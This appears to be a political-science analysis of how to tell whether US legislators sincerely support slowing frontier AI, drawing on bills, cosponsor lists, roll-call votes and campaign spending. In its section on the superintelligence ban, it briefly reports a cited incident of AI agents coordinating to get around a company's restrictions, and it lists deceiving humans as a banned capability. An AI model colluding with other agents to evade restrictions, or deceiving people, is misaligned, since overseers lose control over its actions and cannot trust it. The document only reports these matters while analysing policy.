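- New data centers don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only if the affected communities agree.

That makes eight conditions if each is counted separately, and only the first mentions a danger to humanity. The bill's opening findings are also mixed. Of the ten warnings attributed to business leaders and scientists, six are at least partly about AI replacing workers. Only one, from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, gives a probability that AI will wipe out humanity (10 to 20 percent). But the next set of findings is entirely about regulating or slowing AI, and includes quotes from both the 2023 letter in favor of a six-month pause and the later call to prohibit superintelligence.

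The bill's supporters and reporters have described it accurately but emphasized different parts of it. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, called the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". On the same day, Daly's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with a statement that began with government surveillance and sexual deepfakes (Ocasio-Cortez's office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

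A cosponsor may therefore care about any of these things, and some may think extinction is science fiction. A member who does fear extinction may refuse to sign because the halt would be hard to end, or because companies could keep training models in their existing data centers. The House version had nine cosponsors in late June, all Democrats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). With Ocasio-Cortez, that is about 5% of House Democrats, but this figure doesn't measure how many want to pause AI because of the risk of extinction.

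### The bill to pause AI and ban superintelligence

A later bill from Sanders was much more specific. He and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and released it on 23 September. It appears to be the only federal bill of 2025 or 2026 that would pause frontier development outright.

The pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That is a tenth of the threshold in Hawley's bill, and low enough that it probably includes GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The bill combines the pause and licensing with a permanent ban on superintelligence, and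 a cosponsor might care about only one of the three.

Roll Call reported that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Depending on how the department interpreted this provision, the ban could cover models far short of superintelligence.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, justified the bill almost entirely by the risk of losing control of AI, citing examples such as the OpenAI agents that had coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. It no longer argued from jobs or electricity. Sanders's fear of losing control of AI is more plausibly sincere than it was in March, since he has now put it at the center of a bill. But the September warnings had also made the subject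 far more rewarding to talk about. Axios concluded that even if the bill failed, it showed that Sanders believed there was an audience for more aggressive AI policy. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress and treated it as a guide to how progressives were approaching the midterms and the 2028 presidential race.

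The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, comes closer to restraint than its name suggests. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). This emergency power is close to a power to block, although the government could use it against a model that is already running.

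| Bill | Introduced | Sponsor and known cosponsors | Last known status | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | 29 September 2025 | Hawley (R); Blumenthal (D), Blackburn (R) | In Senate Commerce Committee | Testing |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | 25 March 2026 | Sanders (I); none at introduction | In Senate Commerce Committee | None; could slow AI indirectly |
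| House version of the data-center bill | June 2026 | Ocasio-Cortez (D); nine Democrats | Introduced | None; could slow AI indirectly |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | Introduced | Close to a power to block |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 23 September 2026 | Sanders (I) and Casar (D) | No number yet at release | Pause, licensing and ban |

The cosponsor counts come from different dates, and some may have grown since. None of these bills appears to have had a committee vote. All of them will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Sponsors who reintroduce them will have to collect cosponsors again, which will show who is still willing to sign.

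### What a short list of names can mean

A short list shows that a bill has no organized coalition behind it. It doesn't show how many members agree with the bill. If no opponent of a bill signs it, then

number of supporters = number of signers / share of supporters who sign

The House data-center bill had ten signers, including its sponsor. That would mean it had 20 supporters if half of them signed, or 100 if only one in ten did. Nobody has measured the share of supporters who sign AI bills, but there are several reasons to think it is low.

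Many members may never have been asked to sign on. The superintelligence ban came out just before the House was due to leave for a six-week recess, so its sponsors had little time to approach colleagues in person. Some members may be waiting for a bill with a better chance of passing. Others may object to the sponsor. A Republican who wants a pause on AI would still hesitate to join Sanders on any bill, and a moderate Democrat in a close race might too.

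Supporters of restraint can also dislike the text of a particular bill. Casar said that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Its chief executive had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi to end "the reckless competition". A legislator with the same views would not be among the cosponsors, even though she wants some form of restraint.

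A low cosponsor count is more informative if the sponsor has spent months asking for signatures and interest groups have lobbied for the bill. Hawley's bill comes closest to this, since it had been available for almost a year before the September warnings and would require only testing. It had two cosponsors in that time, which suggests that few senators cared enough about testing to put their names to it, but even that is uncertain because Thune had a competing bill.

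There are also far fewer signers than the 162 members of the next Congress whom Amram counted as publicly taking catastrophic risk seriously. The reasons above explain part of the gap, and the rest is probably due to members who are worried about AI but don't want to pause it.

### Letters, pledges and questionnaires

Officials also sign letters and pledges, and researchers can treat these signatures in the same way. The wording matters even more because these texts are usually shorter. Rep. Greg Casar's office published a call for congressional hearings with the chief executives of AI companies, and more than a dozen House Democrats signed it, including Ro Khanna and Rashida Tlaib. Someone could sign it because they want to ban superintelligence or only because they want to ask about jobs, so it doesn't belong on any rung of the ladder. One signer, Eleanor Holmes Norton, is the delegate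 for Washington, D.C., and can't vote on the final passage of bills, so signatures are among the few records of her position.

The signatures on ControlAI's British statement show that parliamentarians will publicly associate themselves with concern about extinction from AI, but they don't show support for slowing AI either.

A candidate questionnaire solves part of this problem. An interest group sends every candidate the same questions and publishes the answers, so the wording is fixed and challengers with no record in office are included. Stephen Ansolabehere, James Snyder and Charles Stewart used one from the nonpartisan group Project Vote Smart to compare the positions of House candidates in 1996. But campaign staff often fill in the forms, and many campaigns refuse to answer. Candidates also know who is asking, so those who want the endorsement of a group that favors a pause can tell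 which answer it wants. No published questionnaire from the 2026 campaign seems to give named candidates' answers on pausing frontier AI.

Scorecards add the judgment of the group that publishes them. The group chooses which signatures, statements or votes count, and how much each counts toward a grade. Amram's AI Risk Record, which appeared just after the election, is the clearest example of a scorecard on catastrophic risk. A scorecard that gave credit for the data-center bill would reward members for opposing higher electricity prices, and nearly everyone in Congress would fail if only the superintelligence ban counted.

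Pledges on AI may soon become more common and less informative. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives see the ban as a priority for Democratic presidential hopefuls, and Sanders told Wu that "candidates have got to start talking about it now". Almost nobody has endorsed a ban so far, so a Democrat who does is taking a risk and is probably worried about AI. If Democratic primary voters come to expect an endorsement, unworried candidates will endorse a ban too, and researchers will learn more from the candidates who refuse.

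## What do recorded votes reveal?

A roll-call vote records a position from nearly every legislator at once, including those who have never spoken about AI. Legislators can decline to sign a bill without explaining themselves, but in a roll call they have to vote yes, vote no or visibly miss the vote. However, party leaders usually decide what gets a vote, and they don't seem to have held one in Congress on whether to slow AI.

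### A choice between two options

Each vote is a choice between a proposal and what happens if it fails, which is usually that the law stays as it is. In the simplest theory, a legislator votes for whichever option is closer to what she wants, so the point dividing supporters from opponents lies halfway between the two options.

Suppose the ladder of policies runs in equal steps from 0 (no new rules) to 6 (a ban on superintelligence), with transparency at 1.

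| Proposal | Alternative | Dividing point | Who votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing (2) | No new rules (0) | 1 | Anyone who wants more than transparency rules |
| Pause (5) | No new rules (0) | 2.5 | Anyone who wants at least a power to block |
| Pause (5) | Licensing (4) | 4.5 | Only those who want a pause or a ban |

In the first vote, a senator who wants testing and one who wants a ban would vote the same way. Even a vote on a pause could overstate support for a pause, because some members who would prefer licensing might vote for a pause if the alternative were nothing. Only the third vote separates supporters of a pause from everyone else, and a legislature would have to be far along in regulating AI before it held that vote.

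Real votes are harder to interpret because some members who want strict rules vote against bills they consider too weak. In September 2026, Senate Democrats blocked a House-passed bill meant to protect people from energy costs caused by data centers, arguing that it didn't go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026).

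Many votes also cover a whole package of measures. In May 2025, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for a budget bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In June she said she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. A researcher who coded her May vote as support for overriding state AI laws would have recorded the opposite of her position.

Members also consider how their party, voters and donors will react to a vote. They can't hedge a vote as they might a speech, so these pressures affect votes at least as much as they affect statements.

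### Who decides what comes to a vote

*Setting the Agenda* (Cox and McCubbins, 2005) argues that the majority party in the House keeps measures off the floor if most of its members oppose them. Suppose 200 Democrats and 30 of 220 Republicans supported a pause on AI. Those 230 votes would be enough to pass the House, but Republican leaders would have good reason never to schedule a vote. Without one, the voting record would not show that a majority supported the pause.

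This power over the agenda also distorts the votes that take place. Leaders prefer to hold votes on questions that unite their own party, so roll calls tend to make the parties look more unified than they are.

Senators have more freedom during debate on certain budget measures, when they can demand votes on a long series of amendments, known as a "vote-a-rama". Sponsors often expect their amendments to fail and offer them to make opponents take a position that will look bad later, so they choose wording that is awkward to reject. Before one such session, Chuck Schumer announced that Democrats would offer amendments "again and again" to "put Republicans on the record" (Congressional Record, 2025). Democrats did much the same in April 2026 with amendments on energy prices, according to *‘Vote-a-rama’: Senate rejects amendments on energy bills, FEMA* (Picon, 2026).

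Some decisions leave no record of how each member voted. In a voice vote, members call out together and the chair judges which side won. Under unanimous consent, a measure passes if nobody objects. The Senate records names only if enough senators ask for it, so a roll call may happen because someone wanted it for strategic reasons.

### How ideal-point models work

Researchers combine many votes to estimate each legislator's position, or "ideal point", on a scale. A common version of the model is

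P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(x − c)))

Here *x* is the legislator's position, *c* is the dividing point of the vote, and *b* is how sharply the vote separates people on either side of it. If *b* is 4 and *c* is 0, a member at 0.5 has an 88% chance of voting yes, a member at 0.1 has a 60% chance, and a member at −0.5 has a 12% chance. Researchers use a computer to look for the positions and dividing points that best fit all the votes. They then have to infer what the scale measures from the pattern of votes. In Congress, it mostly measures the conflict between left and right.

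The best-known scores, called NOMINATE, come from a related model with a differently shaped curve. Voteview's *119th Congress > Senate > Vote 358* (2025) applies them to a single roll call. It plots senators by their scores, draws a line between expected yes and no votes, and shades the chart by the probability of a yes.

That vote, on removing a tax credit for private-school scholarships from the 2025 budget bill, split the Senate 50–50. Three Republicans joined the Democrats: Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski, who often do, and Deb Fischer of Nebraska, who is more conservative. Nebraska's voters had repealed a state program that helped pay private-school tuition eight months earlier, and Fischer may have been following them. An ideal-point model cannot represent that reason, so it treats her vote as noise.

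A close vote tells researchers far more about the order of senators than a lopsided one does. There are 4,950 possible pairs among 100 senators. A 50–50 vote puts the two members of a pair on opposite sides in 2,500 cases, while a 99–1 vote does so in only 99, all involving the same person. In the formula above, the information a vote provides about a member's position is

b² × P(yes) × (1 − P(yes))

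A recorded vote gives about one twenty-fifth as much information about the position of a member who was 99% certain to vote yes as about that of a member who was equally likely to vote either way. The standard NOMINATE procedure leaves out votes in which the losing side had less than 2.5% of the total, so a 99–1 vote has no effect on anyone's score.

Congress has taken too few contested votes on AI to build a good scale of members' attitudes from them. The House passed the AI for Main Street Act, which is meant to help small businesses use AI, by 395 to 14. wtfvote.us' *AI for Main Street Act* also gives totals of 707 yeas and 122 nays, which are too high for a single vote in a chamber of 435 and apparently combine two votes. Such errors are a good reason to check vote totals against the chamber's own record.

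General left–right scores are a poor measure of policymakers' attitudes toward AI. Josh Hawley and Ted Cruz both score as conservatives, but Hawley wrote a bill for federal testing of advanced AI, while Cruz led the effort to stop states from regulating it.

### The 99–1 vote

That effort produced the most quoted AI vote in Congress. In 2025, Cruz put a moratorium on state AI laws into the Senate version of President Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have denied states that regulated AI a share of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said it held $42 billion in existing broadband money hostage (Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Senators therefore disagreed about what the provision would do as well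 as whether it was a good idea.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the ten years to five. The text in the Congressional Record would have let states keep enforcing general laws, such as those on child safety online and the use of a person's voice or likeness, but only if those laws dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". The "Temporary pause" in the heading of its main clause refers to a pause on state law, not on AI.

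Blackburn then backed out of the deal. On the Senate floor, Cruz said that it would have passed easily and that Trump had called it terrific. He blamed its collapse on outside interests, including China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and a teachers' union leader. He withdrew the compromise, said that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", and suggested that the Senate use a voice vote to adopt Blackburn's amendment, which would delete the whole provision. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote instead.

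The Senate voted 99–1 to remove Cruz's provision. Cruz himself voted to remove it, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. The Record lists the vote under 30 June because the sitting ran overnight, but Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) gives the correct date, 1 July.

The provision's opponents gave several reasons:

- States already had AI laws that some Republicans thought valuable, and the provision put popular internet grants at risk, according to Axios (2025).
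- Blackburn argued that Congress had failed to pass its own technology laws, while the states were protecting children online and entertainers' names, images and voices. In a statement on leaving the deal, she said it could let big technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".
- Republican dissenters warned of deepfakes, lost jobs and the loss of states' rights, as The Markup (2025) reported. Greene, who as a House member had no vote on the amendment, wrote afterward that "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now."
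- Cantwell defended state consumer protection, and hoped for a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership in AI".

None of these arguments supports slowing frontier AI, and Cantwell's counts against it. Senators who wanted restraint had an obvious reason to vote yes, because states might one day pass laws restraining developers, but almost every other senator had an obvious reason to vote yes too. The amendment created no new rule and left states as free to regulate AI as they already were.

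The vote reveals little about which senators wanted to slow AI. Suppose that 10 of the 100 senators wanted to slow it and that all ten voted yes. Since 99 senators voted yes, 89 of the other 90 did too. The likelihood ratio is then 1 / (89/90), or about 1.01, so a yes vote raises the probability that a senator wanted to slow AI from 10% to 10.1%.

The 99 votes to delete the state-law moratorium don't show that 99 senators opposed it. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to delete it, they needed only four Republicans for a majority. As The Markup noted, a small rebellion settled the matter. The other Republicans could no longer save the provision, and voting to keep it might have hurt them politically at home, where 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties had opposed it. The result is therefore compatible with anywhere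 from four to 52 Republicans sincerely wanting to delete the provision.

Other evidence suggests the real number was well below 52. Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill* took the provision's broad early support as a sign that the party's centers of power agreed with the industry on minimal regulation. The provision was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and two White House technology advisers backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Some Republicans were still circulating similar language that November.

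Tillis doesn't seem to have explained his vote publicly. He may have been the one supporter of the provision who no longer needed to hide his support. Two days before the vote, he had said that his decision not to seek re-election gave him "pure freedom to call balls and strikes", as the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. But Mitch McConnell, who was also retiring, voted with the majority.

Most of the surrounding amendments that night split the Senate almost exactly by party, which makes this result look more meaningful than it is. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues asked why leaders of both parties were "on the same page" about regulating AI, and sensibly left the lawmakers' motives open. One possible motive is re-election, since 58% of Americans in their own April 2025 poll, including 54% of Republicans, wanted strict government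 regulation of AI. Senators who cared only about re-election would have voted the same way as senators who agreed with the public.

A vote on the compromise that Cruz withdrew would have been a better test. Senators would have had to choose between a real five-year limit on state laws and no limit, with the outcome in doubt.

### What state legislators' votes show

State legislatures have held more votes on AI than Congress has. The largest study of these votes is *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, by Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues. They started with a national database of 181 AI bills from 2018 to August 2022, only 27 of which became law, and collected the final-passage votes from 32 roll calls. They mention just over 1,700 individual votes, but their main models use 3,003. The smaller figure probably covers one of the two groups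 they divided the bills into.

Two coders read each bill and classified it as consumer protection if it guarded the public against misuse of AI or promoted equal opportunity. Examples are Colorado's rules on facial recognition and Illinois's bills on AI in hiring. The other bills were mostly about economic development, such as a Utah plan for universities and companies to work together on AI. The classification has no category for frontier AI, and the data end before ChatGPT's release.

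The researchers then estimated how the probability of a yes vote varied with a legislator's party, ideology, chamber and committee, and with conditions in the state. On consumer protection bills, Republicans were about 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote yes (84% compared with 99.8%). Conservatives were also less likely to vote yes after the researchers accounted for party. On the other bills, neither party nor ideology had a clear effect.

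The high percentages reflect control over which bills reach a vote. A bill that reaches a final vote usually passes, and most of the 181 bills never reached one. The study measures disagreement only over those that did, which sponsors may already have made acceptable.

Some of the party gap may also have little to do with AI. Two of the bills counted under consumer protection, Washington State's SB 5092 and SB 5693, are operating budgets that contained small AI provisions, and votes on the state's budgets mostly follow party lines. Washington has 147 legislators, so these two bills could supply up to 294 of the 1,710 consumer protection votes. Repeating the analysis without them would show how much of the 16-point gap remains.

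Parinandi and colleagues also found that AI votes became more partisan over time. Early AI votes divided the parties less than the average vote did, but by 2022 they divided them more. The increase was barely statistically significant, but it fits Jacobson and colleagues' view that sponsors could at first present AI bills as part of whichever policy area was least controversial, because neither party had yet claimed the issue. If they are right, a party-line vote on an AI bill may mainly reflect an older dispute that the bill had become tied to, such as the one over racial discrimination.

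The results on economic conditions are harder to interpret. Each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with about 65% lower odds that a state would adopt its first AI law, and adoption was also less likely when inflation was higher. But in some models of individual votes, legislators were more likely to vote yes when unemployment and inflation were high. The researchers suggest that legislators value AI laws as an economic tool but wait until the economy improves to adopt them.

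The pandemic is a simpler explanation for part of this. Unemployment jumped in 2020, when many legislatures cut their sessions short and passed fewer laws of every kind. The inflation figure is a single national value for each year, so the models can't easily separate its effect from that of anything else that changed that year. Neither result is good evidence about how a recession would affect support for restraint.

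### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, from 2024, addressed frontier AI much more directly. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and withhold any that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The bill went somewhat beyond testing, but it would not have paused or capped development.

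The state Senate voted on the bill twice, so we can check whether any senators changed their votes. The bill passed 32 to 1 in May, with seven of the 40 senators not voting. In August, after the Assembly had approved an amended version by roughly three to one, nine senators voted no. At least one of them must have voted yes in May, since only eight senators had opposed the bill or not voted then.

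The bill had become weaker in the meantime, because its sponsor, Scott Wiener, had dropped a proposed state agency and criminal penalties for lying to regulators. Opposition should have fallen if senators were judging only how strict the bill was. But OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nancy Pelosi had come out against it over the summer. Some senators may have learned about real defects from this debate, and others may have seen that voting yes had become politically riskier. The lopsided vote in May was evidently a poor measure of how firm their support was.

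Legislators also knew that the governor could veto the bill, so a member could vote yes to please worried voters and leave Newsom to deal with the companies. Newsom's decision was harder to treat as symbolic because it would determine whether the bill became law.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill focused on the largest models and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. Taken literally, that objection supports a broader law, but it is also a convenient way for a governor to reject a bill without sounding unconcerned. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Together, the two decisions show his public position more clearly than either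 does alone. He accepts transparency rules for frontier developers but rejected at least one stronger bill.

In June 2025, New York legislators passed the RAISE Act, another law on frontier developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after they agreed to soften it. Their recorded votes in June were for the stricter text and don't show which version they preferred.

### The missing vote on restraint

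As of early December 2026, no national legislature appears to have held a recorded vote on a measure to slow, pause or cap frontier AI development. The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024. That law requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and report serious incidents, but doesn't limit how fast they build new ones.

In Congress, neither of Sanders's bills seems to have reached the floor. Senators of both parties were negotiating a less restrictive bill, but they had not introduced it by late September, and Everett and Gold thought they might not do so before the election.

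The Senate came closest to a vote on controlling superintelligence on 16 September 2026, when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to pass his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would have required companies to build an emergency off switch into superintelligent models, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* (2026). Rand Paul objected, warning that Congress could kill innovation if it acted before it understood the technology. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, described this as the latest failure to advance AI legislation.

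One objection is enough to defeat such a request, so the episode shows only Paul's and Kennedy's public positions. The Express Tribune's headline, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), attributes one senator's objection to the whole Senate. The other 98 senators may have supported the bill, or may have been glad to avoid a vote. Even a recorded vote would not have measured support for slowing AI, because an off switch need not slow development.

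The lack of a vote on restraining AI is weak evidence that few members want to. Republican leaders would probably have kept a pause off the floor whether 5% or 40% of members supported it. Their refusal suggests that they don't want a pause and haven't faced enough pressure to allow a vote on one, but House Speaker Mike Johnson had already said as much openly.

Supporters can bypass the leadership. In the House, 218 members can sign a discharge petition to force a bill to the floor, and their signatures are public. In the Senate, a supporter could propose a pause during the next vote-a-rama. It would probably need 60 votes to survive a procedural objection, but the vote on waiving that objection would be recorded. Senator John Kennedy got such a vote in 2025 on a tax deduction for teachers, and the waiver failed with 54 senators in favor. A vote on an AI pause would produce the first full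 list of senators for and against, though nearly all of them would know beforehand that it would fail.

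## Which tests can tell belief from positioning?

A Senate vote on pausing AI that everyone expected to fail would show which senators want to be known as supporters. To find out what senators believe, researchers need to watch what they do when the rewards for taking a position change. If a senator keeps backing the testing of AI models after her party turns against it, her party's approval can't have been her only reason. Political scientists have built several tests of belief on this logic. Nobody seems to have published one on support for slowing AI, but some of the material for one already exists.

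### Comparing answers with votes

Legislators who want the same policy should vote the same way on it, unless something besides their preferences affects the vote. *The Effects of Party and Preferences on Congressional Roll-Call Voting* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and Stewart, 2001) looked for party pressure in the House by comparing members' answers to Project Vote Smart's questionnaires from the 1996 and 1998 elections with their roll-call votes. Party still helped predict votes among members who had given similar answers.

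Suppose, using invented numbers, that 340 House members answer a question about a power to block unsafe AI models and later vote on one.

| Questionnaire answer | Democrats voting yes | Republicans voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the power | 90 of 100 | 20 of 50 |
| Opposes the power | 16 of 40 | 6 of 150 |

Among members who said they favored the power, 90% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans voted for it. Their stated preferences can't explain that 50-point gap, so party pressure is the obvious possible explanation.

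The gap could also come from a crude questionnaire. If 20 of the 50 Republicans were thinking only of mandatory testing when they ticked "favor", they might have voted no because the bill went further than they wanted. All 20 Republican yes votes would then have come from the other 30, 67% of whom voted yes, and the gap would shrink to 23 points. Project Vote Smart also published the answers under the candidates' names, so candidates could have answered for show, just as they could have voted for show. The test compares a position taken in a campaign with one taken in front of party leaders, and a member's belief may differ from both.

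In 2000, James Snyder and Tim Groseclose devised a version that needs no questionnaire. They estimated members' preferences from lopsided votes, assuming that party leaders don't pressure anyone when the result is certain, and then checked whether party helped to predict the close votes. Matsusaka (2025) applied their test to legislators who had voted against opinion in their districts, and found suggestive evidence of party pressure, but it was not entirely robust and explained little.

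Lopsided votes are an unreliable test of what members believe about AI. When the result is certain, leaders have no reason to apply pressure, but members can also vote for show because their votes won't change the outcome. In the 99–1 vote, Cruz voted to delete his own provision.

Nobody can run either version on restraining AI yet, because Congress hasn't voted on it. Researchers could prepare by asking the members who take office in January 2027 about each rung of the policy ladder before any bill reaches the floor. To match answers with votes, they would have to record names, so they would need to either give up the anonymity that makes officials more candid or persuade them to trust a promise of confidentiality.

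### Members who are leaving

A legislator who isn't running again no longer needs to please voters, so if her votes change after she decides to leave, her earlier votes may have been positioning. Political scientists call voting against constituents' wishes "shirking", although a legislator who does this in her last term may be following her own judgment.

Lawrence Rothenberg and Mitchell Sanders reported in *Severing the Electoral Connection* (2000) that departing House members changed how they voted. Carson, Crespin and colleagues pointed out in *Shirking in the Contemporary Congress* (2004) that this contradicted all previous studies. When they reran the analysis with a separate baseline for each two-year Congress, the result disappeared. Separate baselines matter because everyone's voting shifts more than usual in some Congresses. If many members also happen to retire in such a Congress,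 retirement can look like the cause.

Rothenberg and Sanders (2004) replied that the effect remained if researchers included the baselines properly. But they had combined members who were retiring with members who were leaving to run for statewide office. Crespin, Carson and Jenkins separated the two groups again in *Shirking in the Contemporary Congress Redux*, using 998 observations from the three Congresses between 1991 and 1996. The intervals in the table are calculated from their estimates and standard errors.

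| Departing members | Extra change in voting | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retiring | 0.017 | 0.012 | −0.007 to 0.041 |
| Seeking statewide office | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.000 to 0.056 |

For comparison, the baseline for 1991–92 was 0.047 higher than the one for 1995–96, a much larger difference than either estimate.

Crespin and colleagues concluded that members seeking statewide office changed significantly and retirees did not. Each result holds on its own in a one-tailed test, but the two estimates differ by only 0.011, with a standard error of about 0.019, so the data don't show that the groups behaved differently. The data are compatible with retirement having no effect, and also with it having a larger effect than the one estimated for running for statewide office.

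The clearer of the two results is less useful for finding hidden beliefs, because a House member who runs for governor or senator still needs votes, now from a whole state instead of one district. If her record changes, she may be repositioning for the new voters.

A retiring member's votes could stay stable even if she had been posturing for years. She may have decided to leave long before she announced it, so that the "before" period already includes some of the change. She may also want a job after she leaves office. Dabros argues in *Horizon problems in Congress?* that prospective employers punish opportunism and constituents resent it, which restrains members until the end of their terms. On AI, the job market could push a retiring member either way, since AI companies, their lobbyists, and advocacy groups that want stricter rules all hire former legislators.

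Stable votes could equally mean that the member was sincere all along. Voters tend to keep members whose views they share, so members who last until retirement may have had little reason to hide their own views.

So far, too few departing lawmakers have acted on AI for their behavior to help tell belief from positioning. Thom Tillis and Mitch McConnell were both due to leave the Senate when it deleted the state-law moratorium, and they voted on opposite sides. Mitt Romney, who had announced his retirement in 2023, led a bipartisan group that introduced a bill in December 2024 to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, which would have tested frontier models for extreme risks before deployment, according to ARI's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. Romney had little to gain from voters by then. But he had two weeks left in office, so the bill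 couldn't pass and he risked almost nothing by introducing it, and his cosponsors were not retiring.

A better test would compare departing members with the rest:

effect of leaving = change among departing members − change among those who stay

Subtracting the change among members who are staying from the change among those who are leaving removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone, such as a frightening news story. The sample would still be small. If 60 members were leaving and 375 were staying, and 25% and 20% of them supported a pause, the margin of error on the five-point difference would be about ±12 points, before allowing for errors in measuring each group's initial support.

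### Acts that cost something

An act can separate concerned officials from the rest if only the concerned ones find it worth the price. Let *g* be what an official gains from the act among voters and allies, *c* what it costs, and *v* the value the official places on acting on a sincere concern. An unconcerned official acts if *g* > *c*, and a concerned one acts if *g* + *v* > *c*. The act therefore tells them apart only when

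*g* < *c* < *g* + *v*

Everybody acts if the cost is below that range, and nobody does if it is above, however worried they are. This is where the likelihood ratio of a costly act comes from. A high cost alone isn't enough to tell belief from positioning, because the cost must also exceed the gain.

In 2026 there was money on both sides of that comparison. AI companies' founders, executives and investors funded super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. These descriptions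 and most of the figures below come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The figure for the primaries comes from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

| Spending on the 2026 elections | Amount |
|---|---|
| All AI super PACs, on 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| The two networks, primaries only | $50.7 million |
| Leading the Future, against Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million |
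| Public First, for Alex Bores | About $15 million |
| Leading the Future, general election | About $10 million |

Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member who co-authored the state's RAISE Act, is the clearest case of a legislator opposed by the AI industry's money. But when he ran in the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress, Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him as the industry-funded Leading the Future spent opposing him. Measured only by spending, his record on AI safety helped his campaign more than it hurt it.

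New York's legislature passed Bores's RAISE Act in June 2025, two months before the Leading the Future network existed, so he couldn't have been defying the network when he wrote the bill. Staying with the issue once the attacks began is better evidence of conviction, though by then he was known for it and would have gained little by dropping it. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters punished the position. The RAISE Act is also a much weaker measure than a pause.

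Most legislators faced a smaller threat than Bores did. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on him, or 42% of their primary spending. (Stan's figures for the race total slightly more.) AI money went to 68 seats, about one in seven of those on the ballot. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

The threat probably shrank further after the election. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election race. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", and most Republicans backed by either network also lost. A legislator who demands strict AI rules in December 2026 has less reason to fear the industry than one who did so in the spring, so the later demand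 is weaker evidence of belief. Republicans may also gain from such a demand. In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

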